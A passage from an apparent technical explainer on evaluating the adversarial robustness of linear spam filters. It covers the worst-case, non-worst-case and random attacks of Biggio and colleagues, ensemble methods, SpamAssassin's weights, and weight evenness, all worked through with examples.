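For SpamAssassin's tests, Biggio and colleagues measured a hardness of 1.37 for a single linear filter, 3.01 for an ensemble of three classifiers and 3.25 for an ensemble of ten. The single filter caught 96% of spam before any attack, so TP(0) contributes 0.96 to the sum of 1.37 and all the other terms together contribute only 0.41. Even without a curve, we can tell from this that the filter caught at most 41% of spam after one change. For the ensemble of three, the other terms add up to about 2.06, which is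 compatible with almost any result after one change.

Filters with the same mean can behave very differently. The following three are invented, and each has a hardness of exactly 2.

| Filter | Changes needed by five spam messages | TP at 0 | TP at 1 | TP at 2 | TP at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| E | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

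Filter F is nearly useless before any attack, and its score comes from one message that is very hard to disguise. Biggio and colleagues plot hardness against accuracy on unmodified mail so that such a filter doesn't mislead them. But D and E have the same accuracy and the same hardness, and only their curves show that a spammer who changes one word gets four of the five messages past D and none past E.

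*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, the testing guide mentioned earlier, calls the mean or median distance the most useful single number, but recommends also plotting the curve and extending it until the attack always succeeds. The median number of changes is 1 for D, 2 for E and 0 for F, so here it ranks the filters more sensibly than the mean. It is also easy to read from a fixed-threshold curve, where it is the first strength at which TP is no higher than a half. However, it doesn't show how many changes it takes to disguise the harder half of the spam.

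Hardness also depends on the threshold. In the five-message example, lowering the threshold raised hardness from 2 to 3 but blocked one legitimate message in twenty. A filter that blocked nearly everything would score best on hardness alone. This bias slightly affects the published figures too. The ensemble of ten had an FP of 0.97%, compared with 0.62% for the ensemble of three, so its lead of 0.24 changes may partly reflect more aggressive blocking. A curve of AUC10% avoids this bias because it compares all filters over the same range of FP.

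### What counts as one change?

Hardness is defined "for a given feature set", and the same condition applies to the horizontal axis of the curve. A strength of 5 may mean five words for one filter and five SpamAssassin tests for another. The spammer's effort and the damage to the message differ between the two cases.

The effort needed to change one feature can vary widely in SpamAssassin. Nine of its tests each correspond to a range of a built-in text classifier's output, and only the test for the current range is positive. To turn that test off, a spammer has to move the output into another range, which may take dozens of words and turns on a different test. Other tests detect a malformed header, which a spammer might fix for every message by correcting the mailing program once. The simulation counts each of these as one change. Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of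 equal effort for every feature may not hold in practice.

The same edit can also count differently in two filters that both use words as features. If one also uses pairs of neighbouring words, misspelling "pills" in "cheap pills now" removes the word and two pairs, which makes three changes instead of one. Its curve would extend further to the right even if the spammer did no more work. Dividing n_max by the total number of features does not help, because a 20,000-word vocabulary can include thousands of words that a spammer never needs, and these do not make the filter harder to attack.

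Even which of two filters looks more robust may depend on how the evaluator measures the size of a change. Risse and colleagues show that the curves of two linear classifiers can cross under one measure of distance and not under another. Scionis and colleagues point out that an image classifier may withstand slight changes to all the pixels but be much weaker against changes to a few pixels. For spam filters, counting changed words corresponds to the second kind of attack.

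A filter with a vocabulary of 1,000 single words can reasonably be compared with one that has 20,000, because one change is one inserted or disguised word in both. If the filters use different kinds of features, an evaluator could edit the text of the messages, let each filter extract its own features, and plot performance against the number of edited words. This is slower than changing zeros and ones directly, and the evaluator has to search for the most damaging edits separately for each filter.

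## How do the worst-case, non-worst-case and random attacks work?

To draw an attack-strength curve, an evaluator must choose which words the simulated spammer changes in each message. The 2010 study by Biggio and colleagues used three attacks. Each one goes down a list of the filter's words and makes every change that lowers the score, until it has made n_max changes. The attacks differ only in the order of the list. In the worst-case attack, the words with the largest weights come first. The non-worst-case attack swaps some words in that list at random, and the random attack shuffles the whole list.

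### The worst-case attack

The worst-case attack on a linear filter with Boolean features has four steps.

1. After training the filter, sort its n features by the absolute value of their weights, largest first.
2. Take a spam message and go down the list. If a feature is present and its weight is positive, remove it. If it is absent and its weight is negative, add it.
3. Skip every other feature. Skipped features don't count towards the limit.
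4. Stop after n_max changes, or at the end of the list.

The evaluator sorts the features once and uses the same list for every message. The changes still differ between messages because each message contains different words.

Suppose a filter has a bias of −1.2, a threshold of 0 and a vocabulary of eight words with invented weights. The bad words are "casino" (3.0), "bonus" (2.0), "win" (1.0) and "free" (0.5). The good words are "agenda" (−2.5), "attached" (−1.5), "regards" (−0.5) and "Tuesday" (−0.2). The sorted list begins with "casino", "agenda", "bonus" and "attached". A spam message with all the bad words and none of the good ones scores 6.5 − 1.2 = 5.3. Disguising "casino" lowers the score to 2.3, and adding "agenda" lowers it to −0.2, so the message gets through after two changes. A message with every bad word except "casino" would start at 2.3. With no "casino" to disguise, the attack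 would add "agenda" first.

The pseudocode in the 2010 study has an off-by-one error. Its loop continues while the number of changes so far is less than or equal to n_max, so it can make n_max + 1 changes. The condition should be "less than". The experiments probably did not have this error, because the study's text gives the limit correctly and its curves start at the filters' performance before any attack.

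### Why no other choice of changes does better

In their 2014 procedure, Biggio and colleagues write the spammer's task as an optimisation problem. The spammer turns the message x into the message x′ that minimises

w₁x′₁ + w₂x′₂ + … + wₙx′ₙ

without changing more than n_max features. It takes only a few lines to prove that the sorted list solves this problem.

Let dᵢ be the amount by which changing feature i lowers the score. If the feature is present, dᵢ = wᵢ, and if it is absent, dᵢ = −wᵢ. The score is a sum, so dᵢ doesn't depend on which other features the spammer changes. If S is the set of changed features, then

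g(x′) = g(x) − (the sum of dᵢ over all i in S)

The score is therefore lowest when S contains the n_max features with the largest positive dᵢ, or all features with a positive dᵢ if there are fewer than n_max. A positive dᵢ always equals |wᵢ|, so going down the list in decreasing order of |wᵢ| and skipping every feature whose dᵢ is not positive selects these features.

The changes that lower a message's score most are the same at every threshold, so one edited copy of the test spam gives the lowest possible TP at all of them, and hence the lowest possible AUC10% for that n_max. The threshold affects only how many changes a message needs to get past the filter. For a threshold t, this is the smallest k for which the k largest positive dᵢ add up to more than g(x) − t. In the example, the largest is 3.0 and the two largest add up to 5.5, so a message with a score of 5.3 needs two changes at a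 threshold of 0.

The proof also shows that the attack uses less information than its usual description suggests. Biggio and colleagues assume a spammer with perfect knowledge, who knows the feature set, the type of filter, all the weights and the threshold. They point out that the training mail and feedback from the filter would add nothing. But a spammer who knew only the sign of each weight and the ranking of the absolute values would make the same changes. For example, the attack would be the same if "casino" had a weight of 3.0 or 30, as long as it stayed at the top of the list.

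### Where the proof fails

The proof requires a single sum, so it does not cover the divided filters from the previous section, where the spammer has to evade every classifier that catches the message. Biggio and colleagues show in their 2009 analysis that the minimum number of changes for these filters is the sum of the minimums for the separate classifiers.

Suppose a message exceeds the threshold of one classifier by 1.5 and that of another by 0.5. The first classifier gives weights of 2.0 and 1.8 to two bad words in the message, and the second gives a weight of 1.0 to a third. Disguising the words with weights 2.0 and 1.0 is enough to get the message past both classifiers. A spammer who follows the sorted list needs three changes, because the second change disguises the word with weight 1.8 even though the first classifier already lets the message through. To find the best changes, the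 spammer now has to know the thresholds.

Equal costs are the other requirement. Lowd and Meek use a more general measure, in which changing feature i costs aᵢ and the total cost is

a₁|x′₁ − x₁| + a₂|x′₂ − x₂| + … + aₙ|x′ₙ − xₙ|

Setting every aᵢ to 1 gives the number of changed words. If the aᵢ differ, sorting by weight can fail. Suppose the spammer can spend four units of effort. Disguising one word lowers the score by 3.3 and takes three units, while disguising either of two others lowers it by 2.0 and takes two units. Sorting by weight selects the first word and leaves one unit, which is not enough for another change. Disguising the other two words would lower the score by 4.0. Sorting by weight per unit of effort also fails here, because the first word's ratio is 1.1 and the others' is 1.0. This is the knapsack problem, which an evaluator can still solve for a typical message, but not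 by going down a sorted list.

### Swapping and shuffling the list

Few spammers know a filter's weights, so the 2010 study also simulated spammers who overestimate the importance of some words and underestimate that of others. For the non-worst-case attack, the experimenter starts with the sorted list and swaps n/2 randomly chosen pairs of features, which is 10,000 swaps for a vocabulary of 20,000 words. For the random attack, the experimenter shuffles the list so that every order is equally likely. Both attacks then follow steps 2 to 4.

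The table shows how the three attacks lower the score of the message that contains four bad words. For the non-worst-case attack, suppose the four swaps exchange "casino" with "bonus", "agenda" with "free", "attached" with "Tuesday" and "win" with "regards". The list then begins with "bonus" (weight 2.0), "free" (0.5) and "casino" (3.0). For the random attack, suppose the shuffled list is "Tuesday", "win", "free", "attached", "regards", "bonus", "casino", "agenda".

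| Changes | Worst-case | Non-worst-case | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 5.1 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| 3 | −2.2 | −0.2 | 3.6 |
| 4 | −3.7 | −0.4 | 2.1 |
| 5 | −4.7 | −0.9 | 1.6 |
| 6 | −5.2 | −3.4 | −0.4 |
| 7 | −5.7 | −4.4 | −3.4 |
| 8 | −5.9 | −5.9 | −5.9 |

The message gets through after two changes in the worst-case attack, three in the non-worst-case attack and six in the random attack. All the columns end at −5.9, because each attack eventually makes the same eight changes.

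The proof shows that no other attack can go below the worst-case column in any row. Neither of the other two attacks is guaranteed to beat the other, since a lucky shuffle can beat an unlucky set of swaps. One shuffle in 28 puts "casino" and "agenda" in the first two places, in either order, in which case the random attack also needs only two changes. The shuffle in the table is as unlucky as possible. Over all 40,320 orders of the eight words, the random attack needs 4.3 changes on average and never more than six, and one order in seven needs all six.

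An evaluator therefore has to repeat both attacks with new random orders and average the results. Each run can use one order for the whole test set or a new order for each message. A single order represents one spammer with fixed misconceptions. If "casino" happens to land near the end of the list, it stays intact in every message, and the whole curve shifts. A new order for each message averages out such accidents within one run, so it needs fewer repetitions, but it is less realistic because it represents a spammer whose beliefs about words change from message to message.

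### The random attacker is not ignorant

The 2010 study describes the random attack as the work of a spammer who doesn't know how well the features discriminate between spam and legitimate mail. This spammer doesn't know the size of the weights, but does know whether each of the 20,000 words counts for or against a message, because step 2 checks whether each change would lower the score and step 3 skips those that would not.

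A spammer who didn't know which words were good or bad would flip features at random, disguising good words as readily as bad ones. In the eight-word example, this would make no difference, because the message contains every bad word and no good ones, so every possible change helps. With a realistic vocabulary, the difference is large. Suppose half of the 20,000 words have a weight of +1 and half have a weight of −1, and a spam message contains 80 of the bad words and 20 of the good ones. Of the 20,000 possible changes, 10,060 lower the score, by disguising one of the 80 bad words or adding one of the 9,980 missing good words, and the other 9,940 raise it.

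A blind change therefore lowers the score by only 0.006 on average, or 0.6 over a hundred changes. Over that many changes, chance typically moves the score by around 10 points in either direction, so it is almost as likely to go up as down. In the random attack, a hundred changes lower the score by exactly 100. Only 80 of the 10,060 useful changes disguise a bad word, so the attack disguises about one word in every 126 changes, and nearly all of the drop comes from inserting good words.

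A spammer who has not seen the filter's weights can still guess some of their signs, because "casino" is typical of spam and "agenda" of office mail. But a large vocabulary includes thousands of words with weights close to zero, and the spammer can't tell whether the filter counts a word like "cupboard" slightly for or slightly against a message. Getting one such sign wrong barely weakens the attack. However, the random attack mostly changes these weak words, so it relies most on the signs that are hardest to guess. A spammer who doesn't know the weights would probably do less damage than the random attack does.

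### How the pairs are drawn matters

The 2010 study does not specify how to draw the n/2 pairs for the non-worst-case attack, and the choice of method can change the attack completely. The figures below show this. They are calculated from the definition of the attack and are not published results.

The simplest program picks two places in the list at random, swaps the words there, and repeats this n/2 times. The same place can come up more than once, and some places never come up. A single swap misses a given word with probability 1 − 2/n, so the chance that all n/2 swaps miss it is

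(1 − 2/n)^(n/2) ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.37

In a vocabulary of 20,000 words, about 7,400 therefore keep their places. About 37 of the top 100 words keep theirs, and words from anywhere in the vocabulary fill the other places. The spammer still gets many of the most damaging words early on, but has to go down about 54 places to find 20 words in their original positions.

A program could instead divide the whole list at random into n/2 separate pairs and swap the words in each pair. Every word then moves, and is equally likely to end up in any of the other n − 1 places, so the first 100 places contain practically a random sample of the vocabulary. A full shuffle has almost the same effect because it leaves an average of one word in place, regardless of the list's length. With 20,000 words, the non-worst-case attack would then be nearly indistinguishable from the random attack.

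With a short list, swapping separate pairs can make the non-worst-case attack weaker than the random one at first. In the eight-word example, the first change lowers the score by 3.0 in the worst-case attack, by an average of 1.8 after four independent swaps, and by an average of 1.4 after the random attack's full shuffle. With four separate pairs, the average is 1.2, because "casino" can never come first.

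In the study, the non-worst-case and random attacks had clearly different results on word-based filters, which suggests that the program drew the pairs independently. Anyone who repeats the experiment should report how they drew the pairs, since "n/2 random swaps" doesn't specify whether the draws are independent.

Independent draws also make it easy to vary the spammer's knowledge by changing the number of swaps, m. After m swaps among n words, about e^(−2m/n) of the words are still in place. With 20,000 words, 2,000 swaps leave 82% in place, 20,000 swaps leave 14%, and 40,000 leave 2%. The non-worst-case attack uses only one value of m. An evaluator could plot curves for several values to see how much partial knowledge matters.

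### Other ways to simulate partial knowledge

Random swaps are a crude model of a spammer's mistakes. A spammer who estimated the weights from a sample of mail would mostly confuse words of similar importance, placing "agenda" above "casino" but rarely "Tuesday" above "casino". In a random swap, "casino" is as likely to swap with "Tuesday" as with "agenda". The non-worst-case attacker therefore ranks over a third of the vocabulary perfectly and the rest at random. To simulate estimation errors, an evaluator could add random noise to each weight and re-sort the features, or train a substitute filter on other mail, as some later researchers did.

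The 2010 study mentions another model that its experiments did not use. The spammer guesses some of the filter's good and bad words and roughly how important they are, and the simulation changes only those words. Unlike swapping, this limits what the spammer can achieve. If the spammer in the example knows only "agenda", "bonus" and "free", using all three lowers the score from 5.3 to 0.3, and the filter still catches the message however large n_max is. The attack-strength curve for such a spammer can level off above zero, whereas under random swaps it eventually falls as far as in the worst case.

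The better model depends on the kind of ignorance an evaluator wants to study. The restricted model suits a spammer who works from a short list of well-chosen words and never wastes a change, while the swapped list suits a spammer who has beliefs about the whole vocabulary but is wrong about many of the words.

### Which question each attack answers

The worst-case curve is a lower bound on how much of the test spam the filter will catch at each threshold, whatever the spammer knows, if the spammer changes at most n_max features per message. In their 2009 analysis, Biggio and colleagues give a reason for starting from such a pessimistic case. They divide the spammer's work into choosing which features to change and finding edits that change them. Because comparing the effort of changing different features is often very difficult, they consider it safer for the designer to assume that the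 spammer knows the features and can always find a way to change them. The designer can then make evasion harder by forcing the spammer to change as many features as possible.

The bound limits the number of features a spammer changes, not the effort it takes to change them. Moving an advertisement with 40 bad words into an attached image is a single edit, but it removes all 40 words from the text, so the bound for n_max = 10 does not cover it.

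The gap between the non-worst-case curve and the worst-case curve measures how much protection a filter gets from the spammer's mistakes about its weights. If the weights are all equal in size, as in the simplified filter with 300 features in the previous section, every useful change lowers the score by the same amount. The order of the changes then doesn't matter, and all three attacks give the same curve. Keeping these weights secret would not slow down a spammer who knew their signs.

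For the eight-word filter, by contrast, a spammer who knows the ranking needs two changes, while one who doesn't needs an average of 4.3. The filter loses this extra protection if the spammer learns the ranking, so that protection doesn't count as robustness. Biggio and colleagues contrast security by obscurity, which relies on keeping details of a system secret, with security by design, which doesn't. A filter that does well only against the non-worst-case attack has security by obscurity.

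The random curve measures the damage done by a spammer who makes only helpful changes but doesn't know which help most. A spammer whose changes sometimes make a message look more like spam will do less damage, so the curve is not an upper bound on the filter's performance. A steep random curve is a serious warning that a spammer can defeat the filter without knowing which words matter most. A flat curve is much weaker evidence of safety, because with a vocabulary of 20,000 words, a random order takes a long time to reach the few words with large weights, even if changing ten of them would get most of the spam through.

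## What did the three attacks show on real mail?

The 2010 study by Biggio and colleagues applied the three attacks to filters that use 20,000 words as features and to filters that use SpamAssassin's yes-or-no tests. On the word-based filters, a spammer who didn't know which words mattered most needed at least twenty times as many changes to do the same damage. Among the SpamAssassin filters, the one that did best in the worst-case attack did worst in the random attack.

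The study mainly aimed to find out whether an ensemble, a combination of several trained filters, is harder to evade than a single filter. Some researchers had argued that it must be, because a spammer has to defeat more than one filter. Biggio and colleagues point out that this claim lacked clear evidence, and that an earlier study of biometric systems had found that an impostor could defeat a system that checks several traits by faking just one. Biggio and colleagues therefore tested a different argument, from Kolcz and Teo, that averaging several filters spreads the weight over more words, so a spammer has to change more of them.

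Biggio, Fumera and Roli had already asked this question about several linear filters in a conference paper earlier that year, *Multiple classifier systems under attack* (2010). The journal study discusses the two ways of building an ensemble more thoroughly and reports more experiments.

### Bagging and the random subspace method

The members of an ensemble have to differ, or averaging them would change nothing. Bagging gives each member different training messages. The program draws a message at random from the N training messages, puts it back, and draws again, so some messages come up several times and others never. After N draws, the chance that a given message has never come up is

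(1 − 1/N)^N ≈ 0.37

so each member sees about 63% of the training mail. The study also tried samples of 0.5N and 0.3N draws, with which a member sees about 39% and 26% of the messages.

The random subspace method trains each member on all the messages but only a random subset of the features, which was 30%, 50% or 80% in the study. This is almost the same as the averaging method of Kolcz and Teo, who set the unselected features to zero in the training mail.

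To combine M members, the program averages their weights for each feature:

wᵢ = (wᵢ from member 1 + … + wᵢ from member M) / M

A member trained without a word contributes a weight of 0 for that word. If one member gives "casino" a weight of 3.0, a second gives it 2.4 and a third was trained without it, the ensemble's weight is the average, 1.8.

The result is again a linear filter with one weight per feature. It takes longer to train than a single filter, but scoring a message takes no more work. The worst-case attack still finds the best possible changes, because it has only one sum to lower.

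The ensembles had 5, 10 or 20 members. Bagging used three sample sizes and the random subspace method used three subset sizes, so each method had nine versions. The experimenters built every version with both logistic regression and the linear support vector machine, which gave 36 ensembles to compare with two single filters. Because each ensemble depends on random draws, they repeated the experiments five times and averaged the results.

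### The word-based filters before the attack

The TREC 2007 collection contains 25,220 legitimate messages and 50,199 spam messages. The experimenters used the first 20,000 messages for training. They split these into words using SpamAssassin's rules and kept the 20,000 words with the highest information gain, which measures how much knowing whether a word is present reduces uncertainty about whether a message is spam.

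The support vector machine's setting C controls how heavily errors on the training mail count. The experimenters tried six values from 0.001 to 100 and kept the one with the best AUC10% in five-fold cross-validation on that mail. They therefore tuned the filter only for unmodified mail, as most developers would.

Before any attack, logistic regression had an AUC10% of 0.0994 and the support vector machine 0.0993. All 36 ensembles scored between 0.0992 and 0.0997. These small differences correspond to larger relative differences in missed spam. Averaged over the thresholds in the range, the single logistic regression filter missed 0.6% of the spam and the best bagged ensembles missed 0.3%.

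Biggio and colleagues write that both ensemble methods almost always did slightly better than the single filter. Their results support this for bagging and for the random subspace method with logistic regression. With the support vector machine, however, only three of the nine random subspace ensembles scored higher than the single filter, while five tied with it to four decimal places and one scored lower.

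### How many words does the spammer have to change?

The study directly compares the three attacks in one set of figures, which gives the number of words the spammer must change to lower the AUC10% of logistic regression to 0.08.

| Attack | Changes needed |
|---|---|
| Worst-case | fewer than 20 |
| Non-worst-case | more than 60 |
| Random | more than 400 |

At that level, about one spam message in five gets through, averaged over the thresholds in the range, compared with one in 170 before the attack. In the worst case, a spammer can achieve this by changing fewer than 20 words per message, less than a thousandth of the vocabulary. With more changes, the curves of all the word-based filters fall to zero.

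The gap between the first two attacks fits the earlier calculation for independent swaps, in which the spammer has to go about 2.7 times as far down the list to find a given number of words still in place. Words further down also have somewhat smaller weights, so a ratio of a little over three is plausible.

The random attack is much less practical for a spammer than it looks from the figure of 400. Nearly all its changes are insertions, so the spammer would have to add most of a page of unrelated words to every advertisement, and four out of five messages would still be caught. A real spammer, who doesn't know the sign of every weight, would probably need even more words.

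### Which ensembles helped?

In the worst-case attack, every version of bagging made both learning algorithms more robust, and smaller training samples worked better than larger ones. The random subspace method slightly helped logistic regression, except when the ensemble had only five members. The benefit grew with the number of members, but the method never helped the support vector machine.

For the two weaker attacks, the study reports results for only one version of each ensemble method, with ten members and a sample or subset size of 50%. The table compares each ensemble with the corresponding single filter.

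| Learning algorithm | Ensemble | Worst-case | Non-worst-case | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Bagging | better | slightly better | slightly better |
| Logistic regression | Random subspace | slightly better with 10 or 20 members | slightly better | slightly better |
| Support vector machine | Bagging | better | better | better |
| Support vector machine | Random subspace | no better | no better | better |

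Bagging is the safer choice for filters of this kind, since it helped in all three attacks and didn't reduce performance on unmodified mail. But the improvement was modest. The figure of fewer than 20 changes applies to both the single filter and the logistic regression ensembles, so at that level of performance an ensemble can have required the spammer to change only a few more words. Hiding the weights from the spammer helped far more than any ensemble did.

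The last row of the table shows that the random subspace method made the support vector machine more robust to the random attack but not to the other two. An evaluator who ran only the random attack would conclude that the method improves robustness in general.

### SpamAssassin's hand-tuned weights

The second experiment used SpamAssassin 3.2.5, the latest version at the time. Its developers set the default weights by training a perceptron, a simple learning algorithm for linear filters, and then adjusting the results by hand, because they don't consider learned weights reliable enough against spammers. The experiment compared these weights with those that logistic regression and the support vector machine learned for the same tests.

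About half of SpamAssassin's tests were negative for every message in the TREC collection. The experimenters dropped these, which left 549. They used the first 10,000 messages to train SpamAssassin's built-in text classifier, whose output determines the results of some of the tests. They used the next 20,000 to learn the weights and the following 20,000 to test the filters. The text classifier would do unusually well on its own training mail, so learning the weights from that same mail would give too much weight to the tests that depend on the classifier.

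On unmodified test mail, the default weights did worse than both sets of learned weights. The learned weights had an advantage, since they were fitted to mail from the same collection and the default weights were not. The table gives the AUC10% of each single filter and the range across the nine versions of each ensemble.

| Weights | Single filter | Bagging | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.0974 | – | – |
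| Logistic regression | 0.0984 | 0.0977–0.0983 | 0.0971–0.0983 |
| Support vector machine | 0.0983 | 0.0983–0.0985 | 0.0952–0.0982 |

On unmodified mail, the hand-tuned default weights missed 2.6% of the spam, averaged over the thresholds, compared with 1.6% for logistic regression and 1.7% for the support vector machine. An operator who looked only at these results would replace the default weights with learned ones.

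In the worst-case attack, the default weights were much more robust than either single learned filter or the bagged ensembles, which did about as well as the single filters. The random subspace method was more successful here than on the word-based filters. Its ensembles were almost always more robust than the corresponding single filter. At high attack strengths they matched the default weights, and a few did better.

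A likely reason is that only nine of the 549 tests, the ones that report the output of the built-in text classifier, separate spam from legitimate mail very well on their own. Every member of a bagged ensemble has all nine and can rely heavily on them. A member given a random 30% of the tests gets fewer than three of the nine on average, and about one member in 25 gets none, so members have to use the other tests.

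This robustness came with lower accuracy on unmodified mail, where all 18 random subspace ensembles scored below the corresponding single filter. Among the ensembles of 20 support vector machines, those trained on 80% of the tests had an AUC10% of 0.0982 before the attack, those trained on 50% had 0.0973, and those trained on 30% had 0.0968. The worst ensemble, with ten members and 30% of the tests, missed 4.8% of the spam, nearly three times as much as the single filter. Biggio and colleagues write in their summary of the experiment that the random subspace method improved accuracy as well as robustness, but their results contradict the claim about accuracy.

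For the weaker attacks, the experimenters again used only ensembles with ten members and 50% samples or subsets. Only the random subspace method with the support vector machine improved significantly on a single filter. This combination had also gained the most in the worst case.

### The ranking reverses

The most important result of the SpamAssassin experiment concerns the single filters. The ranking of the default and learned weights depends on the attack.

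| Attack | Default weights compared with the single learned filters |
|---|---|
| None | worse |
| Worst-case | much better |
| Non-worst-case | about equal |
| Random | worse |

A filter that withstands the strongest attacker better than its rival can still do worse against weaker ones. A filter's worst-case curve is a lower bound on its own performance in the other two attacks, but it doesn't determine how far above that bound the filter will be. The default weights have a higher bound than the learned filters, but when the spammer has to guess, the learned filters do much better than their bound and the default weights gain less.

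The nine text-classifier tests probably explain this too. If a learned filter puts most of its weight on them, the worst-case attack changes them first, so the filter loses its best evidence early. In a random order of 549 tests, the first of the nine comes about 55th on average, so the filter keeps most of that evidence for much longer. The default weights are spread more evenly over the tests, so the damage from a random change is closer to the damage from a well-chosen one.

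This reversal is the strongest reason to draw all three curves. An evaluator who drew only the worst-case curve would choose the default weights, and one who drew only the random curve would choose the learned weights. Both curves would be correct, but neither evaluator would know that the choice depended on an assumption about what the spammer knows. Together, the three curves show that the default weights are better against a well-informed spammer and that this advantage disappears somewhere near the level of knowledge in the non-worst-case attack.

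SpamAssassin's developers publish the default weights, so a spammer can look them up and rank the tests correctly. Weights that an operator learns from private mail are harder to discover. It may therefore be more realistic to compare the default weights in the worst-case attack with the learned weights in the random attack. The learned weights do better in that comparison, because they did better than the default weights in the random attack, and the default weights can't do better in the worst-case attack than in the random one. But this advantage depends on keeping the learned weights secret. If a spammer finds them out, the operator would have been much better off with the default weights.

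The size of these effects in practice also depends on whether spammers can change the results of SpamAssassin's tests as freely as the simulation assumes.

### One collection and five runs

The study presents most of its attack results as plotted curves, and its only numbers for performance under attack are the changes needed to bring logistic regression down to 0.08. It reports that the default weights were "much" more robust than the learned ones in the worst case, but not how many more tests a spammer would have to change. The text also has no figures showing whether the support vector machine was easier to evade than logistic regression.

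The five runs used the same mail with different random draws, so the standard deviations in the plots measure how much an ensemble's performance depends on chance in building it, not how much the results would change with another collection. Each experiment used one training period and one test period from the same four months of 2007, and neither used the last 25,000 messages. Moving both periods later would have been an easy way to check whether the rankings were stable.

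Chance also matters more in the weaker attacks, where Biggio and colleagues note that the results vary more. It probably matters most for SpamAssassin, because a few tests matter so much. With independent swaps, the test with the largest weight has a 37% chance of staying at the top of the list in the non-worst-case attack. If each run used one order for all messages, there is a one in ten chance that this test lost its place in all five runs, which would make the attack look weaker than it usually is. Biggio and colleagues don't specify whether the program drew a new order for each run or for each message. The finding that the default and learned weights are about equal in this attack is therefore less certain than the large difference in the worst case, where the order of the changes doesn't depend on chance.

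## Why do some filters lose performance more slowly?

Kolcz and Teo proposed an explanation that depends only on the filter's weights. If a few words separate spam from legitimate mail very well in the training set, the learning algorithm gives them very large weights. A spammer can probably guess these words, and changing a handful of them may be enough to get a message through. Kolcz and Teo therefore suggest giving strong words less weight than the training mail supports and weak words more, so that a spammer has to change more words. The filter may lose some accuracy on unmodified mail because it makes less use of its best evidence.

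Their averaging method, which closely resembles the random subspace method, does this indirectly. When logistic regression learns all the weights together, a strong word such as "casino" can account for most of the spam that contains it, which leaves little for "bonus" to explain and gives it a small weight. An ensemble member trained without "casino" gives "bonus" a larger weight. Averaging the members lowers the weight of "casino", since the members trained without it contribute 0, and raises that of "bonus".

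### How to measure evenness

Let W be the sum of the absolute values of all n weights. The bias doesn't count, because no word controls it. F(k) is the share of W that belongs to the k largest weights:

F(k) = (|w₍₁₎| + |w₍₂₎| + … + |w₍ₖ₎|) / W

Here w₍₁₎ is the weight with the largest absolute value, w₍₂₎ the next largest, and so on. If all the weights are equal in size, F(k) = k/n. If one word has all the weight, F(k) = 1 for every k.

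Kolcz and Teo compared filters by their whole F(k) curves. The 2010 study by Biggio and colleagues condenses the curve into one number, the weight evenness:

E = 2/(n − 1) × (n − (F(1) + F(2) + … + F(n)))

E is 0 when one word has all the weight and 1 when all the weights are equal in size. The quantity 1 − E equals n/(n − 1) times the Gini coefficient of the absolute weights, a measure economists use for income inequality.

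In the eight-word filter from the earlier example, the absolute weights are 3.0, 2.5, 2.0, 1.5, 1.0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, so W is 11.2. "Casino" alone has 27% of the total, and "casino" and "agenda" together have 49%. The eight values of F(k) add up to 6.04, which gives an E of about 0.56.

### What even weights can and cannot do

In the worst-case attack, the spammer changes the words with the largest weights first. The first k changes therefore lower the score by at most F(k) × W. They lower it by exactly that amount if the spammer can usefully change all of the top k words in the message. A message with score g(x) can get below a threshold t after k changes only if

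F(k) × W > g(x) − t

For a given W, equal weights give the smallest possible F(k), because the average of the k largest weights is at least the average of all n. Equal weights therefore minimise the possible damage at every attack strength.

The random attack, by contrast, makes its first k changes to a random sample of the message's changeable features, which are the bad words the message contains and the good words it lacks. On average, these k changes lower the score by k times the mean absolute weight of the changeable features. For a given mean, the average drop is the same whether the weights are even or uneven.

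Comparing the eight-word filter with an even version, in which every weight is 1.4 or −1.4, shows both effects. Both filters have a W of 11.2 and a threshold of 0. With a bias of −0.3, the even version also gives a score of 5.3 to the message that contains all four bad words and no good ones.

| Changes | Original, worst case | Original, random order (average score) | Original, random order (share of orders in which the filter still catches the message) | Even filter, any order |
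|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 100% | 5.3 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 100% | 3.9 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 2.5 | 96% | 2.5 |
| 3 | −2.2 | 1.1 | 77% | 1.1 |
| 4 | −3.7 | −0.3 | 44% | −0.3 |
| 5 | −4.7 | −1.7 | 14% | −1.7 |
| 6 | −5.2 | −3.1 | 0% | −3.1 |

In the worst case, the message needs four changes to evade the even filter, compared with two for the original. When the changes are made in random order, each lowers the score by 1.4 on average for both filters. The message always evades the even filter at the fourth change, but the original still catches it in 44% of orders after four changes. The original catches the message less often than the even filter after two or three changes and more often after four or five, and evading it takes slightly more changes on average (4.3 compared with 4).

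Spreading weight evenly across words thus protects a filter against a spammer who knows which words matter most, but it does little against a spammer without that knowledge and can make that spammer's results more reliable.

### Evenness in the 2010 experiments

Biggio and colleagues calculated E for all their filters. The table gives the value for each single filter and the range across the nine versions of each ensemble.

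| Weights | Word-based filters | SpamAssassin's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, single | 0.309 | 0.200 |
| Logistic regression, bagging | 0.330–0.346 | 0.190–0.206 |
| Logistic regression, random subspace | 0.258–0.342 | 0.213–0.287 |
| Support vector machine, single | 0.233 | 0.147 |
| Support vector machine, bagging | 0.252–0.274 | 0.126–0.162 |
| Support vector machine, random subspace | 0.192–0.251 | 0.177–0.434 |
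| SpamAssassin's default weights | – | 0.601 |

Values in different columns aren't comparable, because E depends on how many nearly useless features a filter has. Adding eight words with a weight of 0 to the eight-word filter would lower its E from 0.56 to 0.26 without affecting any attack.

Within each column, E mostly agrees with the worst-case results. Bagging made the word-based filters' weights more even and the filters more robust. It hardly changed the evenness of SpamAssassin's weights and didn't make SpamAssassin more robust. The random subspace method always made SpamAssassin's weights more even and almost always made the filter more robust.

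The main exception is the support vector machine on words. Five of its nine random subspace ensembles had a higher E than the single filter, but none was more robust in the worst case. The most even of the five had an E of 0.251, while two bagged ensembles with an E of 0.252 were more robust than the single filter. A difference of 0.001 in E can't explain that, so the two methods must have changed the filter in some other way that affects robustness.

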